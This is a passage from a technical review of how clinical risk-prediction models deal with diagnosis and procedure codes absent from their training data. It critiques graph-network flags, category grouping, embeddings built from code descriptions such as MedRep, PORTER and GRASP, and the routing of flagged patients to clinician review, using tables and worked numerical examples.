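| Delirium | 11,064 | 5,367 | 8,851 | 4,625 | 3,219 |
| Dialysis | 38,551 | 1,387 | 30,841 | 23,718 | 7,416 |
| High troponin | 38,551 | 1,235 | 30,841 | 23,718 | 7,416 |
| Death within 30 days | 38,551 | 1,444 | 30,841 | 23,718 | 7,416 |
| Death in hospital | 10,998 | 5,499 | 8,798 | 6,148 | 2,425 |
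| Readmission | 5,926 | 2,963 | 4,741 | 3,264 | 1,331 |

The ordinary training sets are 80% of the admissions, and the sizes of the unseen-code sets are averages across runs. Kong and colleagues' table of sample sizes swaps the last two outcomes, which must be a mistake. Their split sizes add up to about 10,998 for hospital death and 5,926 for readmission. *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019), the source of the readmission task, also reports 2,963 readmissions.

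Hiding a tenth of the distinct surgical codes left 38% of admissions with at least one hidden code, because a patient with several codes is more likely to have a hidden one. Few hospitals would see a share that high from small samples or a typical yearly code update.

### A network over the code tree

The model is a relational graph network. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues developed this design for databases of linked facts (*Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, 2017). Here the linked items are the codes and the categories above them. For example, the procedure code 0JHT3VZ sits under the category 0JHT3V, which sits under 0JHT3, and so on up to a single root. Every code and category has its own embedding, which starts with random values.

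The network updates each embedding using those of its neighbors. If h is the embedding of an item, one update is

new h = σ(W·h + Σ W_r × average h of the neighbors with link type r)

The sum is over all link types, W and W_r are weights learned in training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Kong and colleagues use a different link type for each level of the tree, so the network can give closely related codes more weight than distant ones.

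A simplified example, with one number for each embedding and σ left out, shows how this helps with a hidden code. If W is 0.8, the weight for a parent category is 0.5 and the parent's embedding is 1.0, a familiar code whose own embedding has reached 0.6 in training becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.98. A hidden code under the same parent still has its random starting value, say 0.1, and becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.58. Most of that value comes from the parent, whose embedding the network has trained on patients with the familiar code.

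Kong and colleagues also link each complete code directly to every category above it, including the root. These "jump connections" put any two codes two links apart. Otherwise, two codes in different chapters can be fourteen links apart in ICD-10, and the network would need many rounds of updates to connect them. The researchers give the example of anemia and kidney failure, which often occur together but are in separate branches.

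However, a connection through the root may be very weak. The root averages over all the codes linked to it, so each of the 9,320 codes in the surgical data contributes at most about 0.01% of the average. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspected that this kind of averaging had hurt their network on two data sets where the relevant items were connected only through hubs. The network classified 73.2% of items correctly on one of them, compared with 80.9% for an older method. Kong and colleagues did not test their network without jump connections, so nobody knows whether those connections helped.

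The network represents a patient by adding up the embeddings of the patient's codes and taking the largest value in each position across them. A small classifier computes a risk from both results.

### Aligning codes with text

Before training on any outcome, Kong and colleagues used deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) to align the code network with a second network that takes the patient's text as input. Each network produces 20 numbers per admission. Training adjusts both networks so that, across patients, each number from the codes rises and falls with the matching number from the text. A constraint keeps the different pairs uncorrelated so that they don't all capture the same information.

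The total correlation, out of a possible 20, was about 17 in the surgical data, 10.4 in the hospital-death data and 12.7 in the readmission data. In a second stage, the researchers attached the classifier to the code network and trained the two together on the outcome.

They also trained the text network to predict the outcomes on its own, for use when a patient's codes are not yet available. The finished code model doesn't use the text, even though a patient's notes may describe in plain words the procedure behind a hidden code. The alignment can help only indirectly, by giving the familiar codes and their categories better embeddings.

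### The label

The label relies on a second group of codes, withheld from the first stage only. In each run, the researchers picked this group from the codes still in the training data and ran the alignment on admissions with no codes from the group. In the surgical data, this left an average of 19,305 of the 23,718 training admissions.

They then appended a 1 to the starting embedding of each code that was available in the first stage, and a 0 to all the others. The second stage used every training admission, including those with withheld codes, so the network could learn the flag's effect from examples of codes labeled 0 together with patients' outcomes. The hidden codes in the test data were also labeled 0.

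### The cost of the hidden codes

The table gives the AUROC of the plain network, without alignment or labels. Kong and colleagues report AUROC in percent, so 76.4 means 0.764.

| Outcome | Ordinary split | Unseen-code split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 76.4 | 74.6 | −1.8 |
| Dialysis | 97.2 | 87.3 | −9.9 |
| High troponin | 75.9 | 67.4 | −8.5 |
| Death within 30 days | 91.5 | 82.8 | −8.7 |
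| Death in hospital | 90.4 | 84.5 | −5.9 |
| Readmission | 68.6 | 60.4 | −8.2 |

The losses are large for all outcomes except delirium. For death within 30 days, the network misranked 8.5% of pairs in the ordinary split and 17.2% in the unseen-code split. Both splits use records from the same hospital and years, so, unlike in the studies of the ICD-10 switch, a change in treatment or coding rules can't explain the difference.

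Smaller training sets could also explain part of the loss. In the unseen-code split, they were 23% smaller for three of the surgical outcomes, about 30% smaller for the two MIMIC-III outcomes and 48% smaller for delirium. Size is unlikely to be the main cause, since delirium had the largest cut in training data but the smallest loss.

The test patients also had more codes than the training patients, and probably more complicated stays. If a tenth of codes are hidden at random, an admission with one code has a 10% chance of entering the evaluation data, compared with 65% for an admission with ten codes. The test patients' outcomes might have been harder to predict even if all their codes had been in the training data.

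The figures also do not include the loss for a model that ignores unseen codes. The graph network builds each hidden code's embedding partly from related categories and partly from random starting values. Kong and colleagues did not delete the hidden codes from the test records and rerun the network, so it is unclear whether using these embeddings was better than omitting the codes.

### The label's own effect

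The researchers tested four versions of the network on the unseen-code split, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the alignment with text.

| Outcome | Plain | Plain + label | Change | Aligned | Aligned + label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 74.6 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 0.6 | −1.4 | 74.9 ± 1.0 | 75.3 ± 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Dialysis | 87.3 ± 13.1 | 87.4 ± 14.9 | +0.1 | 89.1 ± 12.5 | 95.4 ± 0.7 | +6.3 |
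| High troponin | 67.4 ± 6.9 | 68.5 ± 3.4 | +1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 70.6 ± 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Death within 30 days | 82.8 ± 3.7 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | +1.0 | 83.5 ± 1.9 | 84.4 ± 1.4 | +0.9 |
| Death in hospital | 84.5 ± 3.6 | 85.7 ± 3.6 | +1.2 | 85.1 ± 4.1 | 86.4 ± 4.2 | +1.3 |
| Readmission | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | +0.9 | 61.7 ± 2.6 | 63.4 ± 2.8 | +1.7 |

Apart from dialysis, the label changed the AUROC by less than 2 points in either direction. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the change was smaller than the larger of the two spreads beside it. In the other, adding the label to the plain network lowered the AUROC for delirium by 1.4 points.

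Kong and colleagues don't define the spreads, which are probably standard deviations across runs. If the spread of 13.1 were a standard error over ten runs, the standard deviation would be 41, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 100 that average 87.3. If the spreads are standard deviations and the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.9 on death within 30 days would run from about −0.6 to 2.4, and the gain of 1.7 on readmission would be borderline significant.

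The spreads could also mask a small but steady benefit, because hiding some groups of codes hurts all four versions more than hiding others. A run-by-run comparison would reveal a consistent gain of about one point, if there were one, but the paper gives only averages. Five of the six changes are positive for each network, which is mildly encouraging. However, even if the six outcomes were independent, a useless label would produce five or more gains 11% of the time, and three of these outcomes are related because they come from the same admissions.

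A second measure, average precision, reflects how many of the patients ranked highest had the outcome. On the plain network, adding the label raised average precision for delirium by 0.6 points, although the AUROC fell. On the aligned network, the label raised average precision by 4.1 points for dialysis and 1.2 for hospital death, and changed it by less than 1 point for each of the other four outcomes. For death within 30 days, average precision was 53.5 for the version with both techniques and 53.4 for the plain network.

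The full method recovered only part of the accuracy lost to hidden codes. With codes hidden, its AUROC was 3.0 to 7.1 points below the aligned network's AUROC on the ordinary split. For death within 30 days, the aligned network's AUROC fell from 91.5 to 83.5 when codes were hidden, and adding the label restored 0.9 of the 8.0 points lost.

### Dialysis and the 4.2% average

The 4.2% compares the version with both techniques to the plain network, which has neither. It is the average relative gain on the four surgical outcomes: 0.9% for delirium, 9.3% for dialysis, 4.7% for high troponin and 1.9% for death within 30 days. Without dialysis, the average is 2.5%.

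The label's own contribution depends even more on dialysis. Adding the label to the aligned network gives an average relative gain of 2.1% on the surgical outcomes, but only 0.4% when dialysis is excluded.

The dialysis results probably depend heavily on a few bad runs. A spread of 12.5 around an average of 89.1 would fit nine runs at about 93 and one at about 54, close to chance. In that case, roughly two-thirds of the label's 6.3-point gain would come from improving that one run.

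Such a run may have occurred because the hidden group included a common code for dialysis itself. ICD-10-PCS has separate codes for hemodialysis according to how long it runs each day. If these were among the inputs, the network could "predict" dialysis by finding the code for it, which would explain an AUROC of 97.2 on the ordinary split, compared with 78.9 for the best text model. This would be label leakage, and a gain on such a task would be weak evidence about predictions made before the outcome. Hiding the most common dialysis code would also remove most dialysis patients from the training set. A failed training run could produce the same spread, though, and we can't tell from the published averages which happened.

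### Labeled 0, but still trained

In the second stage, the network trained on patients who had the codes labeled 0 during training, along with their outcomes, and kept adjusting each code's embedding, so these codes were no longer unseen. Suppose a withheld code adds 2.0 to the log-odds of death and 500 training patients have it. By the end of the second stage, the code's embedding can account for most of that 2.0, which leaves little for the label to explain.

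A hidden code in the test data has the same label, but its embedding has not been influenced by any patient. The network therefore learns how much to rely on codes that were absent from the first stage, then applies this to codes that were absent from both. Replacing the embeddings of withheld codes with a shared "unseen" embedding, and redrawing the withheld group on each pass, would have matched the test conditions more closely.

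The label's meaning is unclear for the plain network, which has no alignment stage. Kong and colleagues don't describe another first stage for it. If it had no first stage, the label marked an arbitrary group of codes that received the same training as the rest. The plain network's changes of −1.4 to +1.2 would then be mostly noise, and most of the aligned network's changes are no larger.

The comparison on the aligned network has a different problem, which is that the labeled version withheld codes from the alignment and the unlabeled version apparently did not, so they differed in more than the label. Kong and colleagues point out that withholding codes leaves less data for the alignment, which could hide some of the label's benefit. But withholding could also improve the network even without the label, by training it on codes that the alignment had not covered. A version that withholds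 the same codes without labeling them would separate the effect of withholding from the effect of the label.

### Choosing the model with the hidden codes in view

The validation data contained the same group of hidden codes as the test data. The researchers list 27 combinations of layer count, learning rate and dropout rate for the surgical code models. Choosing among them on the validation data favors settings that happen to work for those codes. A hospital can't choose settings this way for next October's codes, because it has no outcomes for them yet.

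All four versions had this advantage, so it doesn't necessarily favor the label. But it makes the AUROCs on the unseen-code split somewhat optimistic. A stricter test would choose the settings using one group of hidden codes and measure accuracy on another.

The test also measures only part of a flag's possible benefit. Every test patient has an unseen code, so the labels can only help rank these patients against each other. A flag might also correct the average predicted risk for patients with unseen codes relative to everyone else, but this test set can't detect that gain.

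### Calibration and extreme scores

Kong and colleagues do not report calibration, so their study cannot show whether the label improves it. The MIMIC-III models would need correction either way, because half of their training patients had the outcome. Huang and colleagues count 2,963 readmissions and 42,358 admissions without one, a rate of 6.5%. A patient to whom a well-fitted model gives a 50% risk in the balanced sample would have a risk of about 6.5% in the full group. Balancing the sample does not shift AUROC in this way.

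The researchers also expect the network to give less extreme scores to patients with more codes labeled 0, reasoning that these codes are less trustworthy. They did not measure this, and AUROC can't confirm it because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Training doesn't guarantee that the label will make the network's predictions more cautious. If patients with withheld codes die more often than the network predicts, training will make the label raise their predicted risks, including those that are already high. A researcher could check the label's effect by comparing the same patients' scores with and without it, grouping patients by how many of their codes are unseen.

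### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the labeling scheme. Research on the same kinds of prediction has mostly taken other approaches. WashU's *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes* describes a 2025 study from the same university that uses language models to predict surgical complications from preoperative assessments and clinical notes.

Some health-record foundation models still discard unfamiliar codes without labelling them. CLMBR-T-Base drops every code outside its vocabulary, according to *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* found that more than 85% of the events recorded only as a code were outside the vocabulary in the transfer from Toronto to MIMIC. A label that is 0 for nearly every code would give a model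 very little information. *ClinVec* (Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) instead builds embeddings that represent what clinical codes mean.

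## Giving an unseen code a meaning from its description or its place in the code system

A flag marks a code as unfamiliar but gives no information about the condition. Every new diagnosis code has an official description and a place in the code system, and a developer can use either to relate the new code to codes the model has already learned. I42.01 is described as a familial or genetic form of dilated cardiomyopathy, and its parent category, I42, covers diseases of the heart muscle that a model may have learned from thousands of patients.

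### Replacing codes with broader categories

The simplest method is to replace every code with its category before training. The model learns one weight for each category and applies it to any new code in that category. If the weight is 2.0, the patient in the earlier readmission example gets a predicted risk of 26.9% instead of 4.7%, although the new code was not in the training data.

Kiser and colleagues compared the two kinds of input in their study of infections after surgery. They grouped diagnoses with the Clinical Classification Software (CCS), a federal table that assigns ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes to disease groups, and grouped drugs and laboratory tests in a similar way. This reduced the 9,559 inputs from University of Utah Health to 805, all of which also occurred at Intermountain Healthcare. The 7,708 diagnosis codes became 287 groups, with about 27 codes each. They trained the models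 on 70% of the Utah operations and tested them on the other 30% and on all the Intermountain operations.

| Infection | Codes: Utah | Codes: Intermountain | Loss | Categories: Utah | Categories: Intermountain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.143 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.071 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.270 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.021 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.074 | 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.065 |
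| Urinary tract | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.012 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.007 |

The average AUROC loss fell from 0.125 to 0.041, largely because of the improvement for pneumonia. Excluding pneumonia, it fell from 0.076 to 0.048. The models detect infections from records of the 30 days after surgery, so the inputs may include a code for the pneumonia itself. Putting all pneumonia codes in one group would make such cases easy to detect at either hospital. Grouping could not help in this way if a model had to predict pneumonia before it developed.

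The pneumonia result also depends on very few patients. Utah had 44 cases, which leaves about 31 for training and 13 for testing. With 13 cases, an AUROC of 0.953 would normally have a 95% margin of error of about 0.08, but Kiser and colleagues report 0.004. Their intervals seem to describe the average over 1,000 resamples of the test data, so they capture little of the uncertainty from having so few cases. Kiser and colleagues also chose the best of four algorithms separately for each kind of input, so some of the differences between inputs may be due to the algorithm.

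Much of the benefit of grouping had little to do with unseen codes. Kiser and colleagues also trained models on individual codes, drugs and tests, but only those that both health systems used. For pneumonia, this reduced the loss by 0.226, nearly as much as the 0.250 from grouping. These models still ignored every unseen code at Intermountain, so the original model's main problem was that it relied on Utah codes that Intermountain never used. For surgical site infections, grouping only the drugs reduced the loss by 0.054, slightly more than grouping only the diagnoses (0.049), even though Intermountain had no unseen drug names.

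A model with a good AUROC can also have a useless alarm threshold. For sepsis, the model trained on individual codes had an AUROC of 0.890 at Intermountain but an F1 score of 0.050. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that raised an alarm for every patient would also score about 0.05, because 2.6% of Intermountain's patients had sepsis. Grouping the codes increased the F1 score only to 0.092.

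MIT CSAIL's earlier *Predicting Adverse Events Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems* describes how researchers linked the entries in a hospital's old and new record systems to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of medical vocabularies. Models that used both the original entries and UMLS concepts predicted deaths and long stays better than models that used only the original entries. Hospitals still do this kind of mapping. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, converted 99,884 admissions at an Italian hospital to a common format to apply CLMBR-T-Base, the Stanford model.

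### The cost of grouping, and a way to reduce it

Grouping discards detail. A category in which most patients have mild diseases might have a weight of only 0.6. If a patient has a new code for a dangerous disease in that category, and their other inputs total −3.0, the model predicts a risk of 8.3% when the true risk is 26.9%. Grouping also removes detail about codes the model saw in training. In Utah, it reduced the AUROC for sepsis from 0.964 to 0.948. Kiser and colleagues cite a comparison by Rasmy and colleagues in which CCS groups gave the lowest AUROC of the code systems tested and UMLS concepts gave the highest.

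The hospital also has to keep the grouping table current. A code that took effect in October is still unseen if the hospital's table dates from the summer. A new edition of the table can also move an existing code to a different group, which changes the model's input even for patients whose codes are all familiar.

A developer can avoid most of the loss of detail by keeping the original codes and adding their broader categories. For example, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) supplemented H61.23 (impacted earwax in both ears) with H61.2 (impacted earwax) and H61 (other disorders of the external ear). A model can then learn a weight for each level, so an unseen code still receives the weights of its familiar parents.

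How much a new code inherits depends on how training divides an effect between the levels. Suppose k codes under one parent each add e to the log-odds. The model can give the parent a weight of a and each code a weight of e − a, and every value of a fits the training data equally well. A penalty on squared weights settles the matter, because training then minimizes

a² + k(e − a)²

which gives a = ke/(k + 1). With three codes and e = 2.0, the parent gets 1.5 and each code gets 0.5. A new fourth code under the same parent inherits the 1.5, so the patient with a total of −3.0 gets a predicted risk of 18.2%. With only one familiar code under the parent, the new code would inherit 1.0.

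When a committee splits a code, this method can keep the model's prediction exactly the same. The parents of I42.01 are I42.0 and I42. An older model already has a trained column for I42.0, because it used to be a complete code, so a patient with I42.01 turns on the same columns as a patient with I42.0 did before the split. The developer can find these parents by removing characters from the end of the code, without waiting for a new table. The method may not help with a new disease. In April 2020, removing the last character of U07.1, the COVID-19 code, gave U07, a category that was also new to American hospitals' data.

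### Practice with similar codes

Many codes with almost the same meaning are in different branches of the code system or have no shared parent at a useful level. *MedRep* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aspirin 100 mg, which has separate identifiers for a tablet, a capsule and one manufacturer's tablet, so their embeddings are normally unrelated.

MedRep replaces the learned embeddings with fixed ones that represent meaning. Kim and colleagues built them for about 1.8 million medical concepts in these steps:

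1. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, writes a short description of each concept from its name.
2. A smaller text model converts the name and description to a vector, a list of numbers.
3. A graph network adjusts each vector using the concept's official links to other concepts. A penalty keeps the new vectors from drifting too far from the text.
4. The prediction model uses these vectors as its embedding table and does not change them in training.

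Kim and colleagues then trained the model to handle unfamiliar codes. They made extra copies of the training records and, in each copy, replaced some randomly chosen concepts, each with one of the 30 concepts whose vectors were closest to its own. For example, a record containing aspirin tablets might be copied with aspirin capsules instead and the same outcome. This swapping prepares the model for a new code whose vector is close to a familiar one, whereas withholding codes to train a flag prepares it for a code about which it has no information. Swapping can also train the model to ignore differences that matter, such as the difference between two drug doses with similar descriptions.

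They trained four kinds of network on MIMIC-IV and tested them at two other hospitals without further training. Concepts outside the MIMIC-IV vocabulary made up 19% of the concept occurrences in patients' records at Stanford and 36% at Seoul National University Hospital. The table gives the average AUROC at these two hospitals for death, long stays and readmission. MedTok is a rival method that converts codes to a shared set of tokens, also using descriptions and links between codes.

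| Network | Ordinary embeddings | MedTok | MedRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.668 |
| BEHRT | 0.725 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| BEHRT-DE | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| Med-BERT | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.771 |

The published AUROC for RETAIN with MedRep, 0.3207, is an obvious misprint, and the other averages imply about 0.668. For the other three networks, MedRep raised the AUROC by 0.031 to 0.056 at the new hospitals but by only about 0.01 on MIMIC-IV itself. This is what we would expect if the vectors help mainly with unfamiliar codes. However, the averages leave out predicting long stays in Seoul, because every model had an AUROC below 0.6 on that task.

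The evidence for swapping is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested the parts of MedRep separately on Med-BERT, averaging over all three hospitals. Text vectors alone raised the AUROC from 0.768 to 0.788. Adding only the graph to the text lowered it slightly to 0.783, and adding only swapping lowered it to 0.786, but adding both raised it to 0.806. The researchers suggest that swapping works better when the vectors reflect the links between concepts. However, they report no spread for these averages, and they chose the number of extra copies separately for each model and task, which gave the versions with swapping more chances to score well.

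### Computing embeddings from descriptions

PORTER, the model Guo and colleagues built in Toronto, uses a text encoder called BioLORD to convert the description of each event to a vector, instead of using an embedding table for a fixed list of codes. BioLORD's developers trained it to match biomedical names with their definitions. Any code with a readable description therefore gets a vector, even if the code is new. The encoder is frozen, so training on patient records does not change it, and the hospital needs to compute each code's vector only once.

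Numbers take a separate route. If a laboratory result comes with a normal range, PORTER converts it to a position in that range, with 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper. A potassium level of 6.0 with a range of 3.5 to 5.0 becomes (6.0 − 3.5)/1.5 = 1.67. A small network uses this position to produce two lists of numbers, γ and β, and adjusts the event's vector:

new vector = (1 + γ) × text vector + β

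A larger network then processes the patient's events in order. It is trained to predict the next event. After training, its summary of each patient is the input to a separate logistic regression for each outcome.

Guo and colleagues compared PORTER with a fixed-vocabulary model with the same main network and training data. The table shows their results alongside those of the earlier renaming test, in which the hospital's own names replaced the standard descriptions and only 2 descriptions appeared in both versions. The random-vector network in that test is a version of PORTER that does not use the meaning of the descriptions.

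| Model | Toronto, original names | Toronto, new names | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random vectors | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.884 | Could not run | 0.810 |
| Fixed vocabulary, trained on the new names or on MIMIC | – | 0.873 | 0.848 |

Under the new names, PORTER's AUROC fell by 0.036, while that of the version with random vectors fell by 0.099. PORTER then scored 0.068 higher than the other version, and this difference is the clearest measure of what meaning adds because the patients, events and outcomes were identical. Guo and colleagues describe PORTER's 0.848 as 97.1% of the 0.873 achieved by the model trained on the new names. That percentage overstates how much performance PORTER kept, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, PORTER kept 93% and the version with random vectors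 kept 75%.

On MIMIC, using the events' meaning raised the score by only 0.011. The random version scored about the same as the fixed-vocabulary model, which dropped 69% of events, so keeping unfamiliar events without their meaning was hardly better than discarding them. Meaning alone was not enough to beat the fixed-vocabulary model either, since PORTER scored lower than that model on MIMIC, at 0.804, without its separate route for numbers.

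The choice of text encoder mattered more than its size. Qwen3, a general-purpose encoder more than 60 times as large as BioLORD, reached 0.840 under the new names, and another general-purpose encoder, BGE-M3, reached 0.818. On MIMIC, neither differed significantly from BioLORD. Guo and colleagues suggest that PORTER mainly needs an encoder that assigns similar vectors to different names for the same concept, which is close to what BioLORD's developers trained it to do.

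Guo and colleagues refitted the final step on the new data for PORTER too, which probably makes its losses look too small. The renaming test gave new names to familiar conditions, which resembles a code split or a move to another hospital, so it provides little evidence about a disease that no training patient had.

In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) tested GRASP, a model that also converts descriptions to vectors, without refitting its network. *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a trade press summary, reports that they trained it on 391,921 people in UK Biobank to predict 21 diseases and death, then applied it in Finland and at Mount Sinai in New York. GRASP did significantly better than the same kind of network with random vectors on 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland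 and 5 of 22 in New York.

GRASP could also use New York's ICD-10-CM codes directly. When researchers first mapped the diagnoses to a common vocabulary, GRASP's C-index was 0.056 higher than that of a model using only age and sex. With the raw codes, it was 0.036 higher, almost two-thirds of the gain with mapping. The predicted risks still needed recalibration for each new population. These outcomes develop over years, so the gain may differ for a model of complications during one hospital stay.

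### Whole records as text

A hospital can also give a language model the patient's entire record as a list of descriptions. Hegselmann and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which reads up to 8,192 tokens of the list and returns a single vector for the patient. They trained a logistic regression on these vectors for each outcome. The language model was not trained on private hospital records, and it reads the description of an unseen code like any other line in the list.

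On 15 tasks with Stanford patients, the method had an average AUROC of 0.769, the same as the Stanford-trained CLMBR-T-Base. A simpler model, built from decision trees and counts of each code, reached 0.777. Concatenating the vectors from Qwen3 and CLMBR-T-Base gave 0.788, so each contained information that the other lacked.

In UK Biobank, where CLMBR-T-Base could accept only 16% of the distinct codes, the language model had an AUROC of 0.751 and CLMBR-T-Base 0.736. The language model's AUROC fell to 0.743 when Hegselmann and colleagues restricted its input to the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could accept. About half of its advantage therefore came from the additional codes and half from better use of the shared ones. The additional codes made up 84% of the distinct codes but raised AUROC by only 0.008, which again suggests that the familiar codes carry much of the same information. The language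 model was significantly better than CLMBR-T-Base on 6 of 25 tasks with all the codes and on 2 with the restricted set.

The method requires far more computing. Encoding the Stanford patients took almost 22 hours with Qwen3, compared with about 6 minutes with CLMBR-T-Base. Guo and colleagues tested a similar method on their Toronto patients, and PORTER did better on 69 of 74 tasks with 1/329 of the computing. PORTER had an advantage because, unlike the language model, it was trained on that hospital's records.

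### When a description misleads

All these methods assume that codes with similar descriptions or positions carry similar risks. This assumption often fails for codes that differ by only a few words. "Subdural hemorrhage without loss of consciousness" and "subdural hemorrhage with deep coma" have similar wording but very different prognoses.

Text encoders also match some terms to the wrong meaning. *ArcMAP* (2026) tested how often encoders matched British hospitals' names for drugs and tests to the correct standard concept. The top-ranked match from one encoder, BioLORD, was correct for 92.9% of drug names but only 37.0% of laboratory test names. Hospitals' laboratory test names are probably harder to interpret than official code descriptions, so encoders may have a lower error rate on new ICD-10-CM codes.

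*Phecoder* (2026) ranked 67,632 ICD diagnosis codes by how closely their descriptions matched each of several expert-defined disease groups. For the median disease, the top 100 codes included 81% of the experts' codes with BioLORD and 86% with the best encoder. Results ranged from 74% for symptoms to 97% for pregnancy. Similar descriptions are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which codes belong together, and codes in the same group can still have different risks.

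An invented example compares using a new code's description with using a flag. A simple model estimates the code's effect by averaging the weights of the familiar codes with the most similar descriptions. The patient's other inputs total −3.0, and the flag has a weight of 0.8, as before.

| New code | True effect | Effect from description | True risk | Ignoring the code | Flag | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
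| Dangerous, with dangerous neighbors | 2.0 | 1.8 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Harmless, with harmless neighbors | 0 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Dangerous, with harmless neighbors | 2.0 | 0.3 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |

The description gives much better predictions than the flag for the first two codes because it distinguishes between them. For the third, it does worse than the flag, and the predicted risk of 6.3% comes with no sign that the model has never encountered the code. The flag is less accurate on average in this example, but it marks the code as unseen.

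### Combining a meaning with a flag

A model can use both. If m is the effect estimated from the description, the earlier formula for the log-odds becomes

s = b + w·x + u(v + k·m)

where u and v are still the flag and its weight, and k sets how far the model relies on the description. The developer estimates v and k from withheld codes. If descriptions usually exaggerate the differences between codes, k will be below 1. With k = 0.7 and v = 0.2, the three patients in the table get predicted risks of 17.7%, 6.1% and 7.0%. The combination is a compromise that should reduce the average error over many codes. It barely helps the third patient, because nothing in the input shows that this particular description is misleading.

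Withholding codes is harder in a model such as PORTER. If the developer marks a code as unseen in one training pass but uses it normally in the next, the network still learns how to interpret that code's description. The flagged examples are then easier than examples with truly new codes, and the model will learn to rely too much on descriptions. To avoid this, the developer can divide the codes into, say, five groups and train five copies of the network, each without one group. Patients with codes from the missing group then provide fair examples for estimating v and k, but training takes five times as much computation.

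The flag would also be more useful if it measured the distance between a new code's vector and the nearest familiar one, rather than only whether the code was absent from the training vocabulary. The distance would be small for a renamed or split code and larger for a condition unlike any in the training data. When Guo and colleagues renamed the Toronto events, almost every description was new, so a flag based on absence would have been on for nearly every event, even though PORTER still had an AUROC of 0.848. Distance can't identify a dangerous code with harmless neighbors, so the hospital should still keep the list of training codes and check new codes against it.

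Guo and colleagues' main comparisons vary the text encoder and the handling of numbers, and Kim and colleagues vary the text, the graph and the swapping. Neither tests an unseen-code flag. PORTER already has an input that marks whether an event has a numeric value and how the software scaled it, so adding a similar mark for unfamiliar descriptions would be a small change. The closest test of combining a flag with a code's meaning is the graph network with seen and unseen labels, which took meaning from the code tree. Outside dialysis, the labels changed its AUROC by less than 2 points, but its embeddings did not come from descriptions, so the result may not apply to PORTER or MedRep.

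## Using flags to review predictions and to decide when to update a model

Even when a model has a trained flag and a meaning for each new code, its predictions for some patients with unseen codes will be badly wrong. A hospital can use the flag to choose which predictions a clinician should check. It can also count the flags each month to decide when to update the model.

### Sending flagged patients to review

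In selective prediction, a model withholds some of its predictions and a person handles those cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes such a system with two functions. One computes the prediction, and the other is 1 if the hospital uses that prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is the share of patients whose predictions the hospital uses, and selective risk is the average error among them. Withholding more of the doubtful predictions usually lowers selective risk, but it also lowers coverage and leaves more cases for people to handle.

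Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 10,000 admissions, and 5% of them have an unseen-code flag. The model is wrong for 20% of the flagged admissions and 10% of the others. That makes 100 errors among the 500 flagged admissions and 950 among the other 9,500, an overall error rate of 10.5%. If the hospital withholds the flagged predictions, coverage falls to 95% and the error rate for the remaining predictions is 10%.

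An improvement of half a percentage point looks hardly worth the trouble. It is small because few patients have a flag. If q is the share of flagged patients, the error rate falls by

q × (error rate with a flag − error rate without) = 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.005

The flag still helps reviewers. They find 100 errors in 500 flagged cases, whereas they would find about 52 in 500 admissions chosen at random.

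The hospital benefits only if the reviewers make fewer errors than the model. If they are wrong about 5% of the flagged patients, they make 25 errors instead of the model's 100, and the total falls from 1,050 to 975. If they are wrong about 20%, the total stays at 1,050, and the review still takes 83 hours at ten minutes a case. Clinicians have one clear advantage over the model because they can read the new code.

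Choosing predictions for review by counting wrong yes-or-no answers can also select the wrong patients. In the earlier readmission example, the model ignored a new code and predicted a risk of 4.7% when the true risk was 26.9%, yet the answer "no readmission" is right for 73% of such patients. For a patient whose true risk is 50%, even a perfect model's yes-or-no answer is wrong half the time, so a system that minimizes wrong answers would withhold that patient's prediction first.

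Fisch and colleagues propose withholding a prediction when the stated risk is unreliable, so that the remaining predictions are well calibrated. They train a second network on artificially altered inputs to choose which predictions to withhold. On image classification and lung cancer scans, this reduced calibration error by up to about a quarter compared with simpler rules, such as withholding the least confident predictions. Hiding familiar codes would be the natural way to alter hospital records for this training, but their experiments did not include coded records.

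### When most patients have a flag

The flag helps reviewers only while it separates a minority of patients from the rest. In the table, the error rates stay at 20% and 10%, and only the share of the 10,000 admissions with a flag changes.

| Share flagged | Overall error rate | Cases to review | Errors per 100 flagged cases | Errors per 100 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 500 | 20 | 10.5 |
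| 50% | 15.0% | 5,000 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 98% | 19.8% | 9,800 | 20 | 19.8 |
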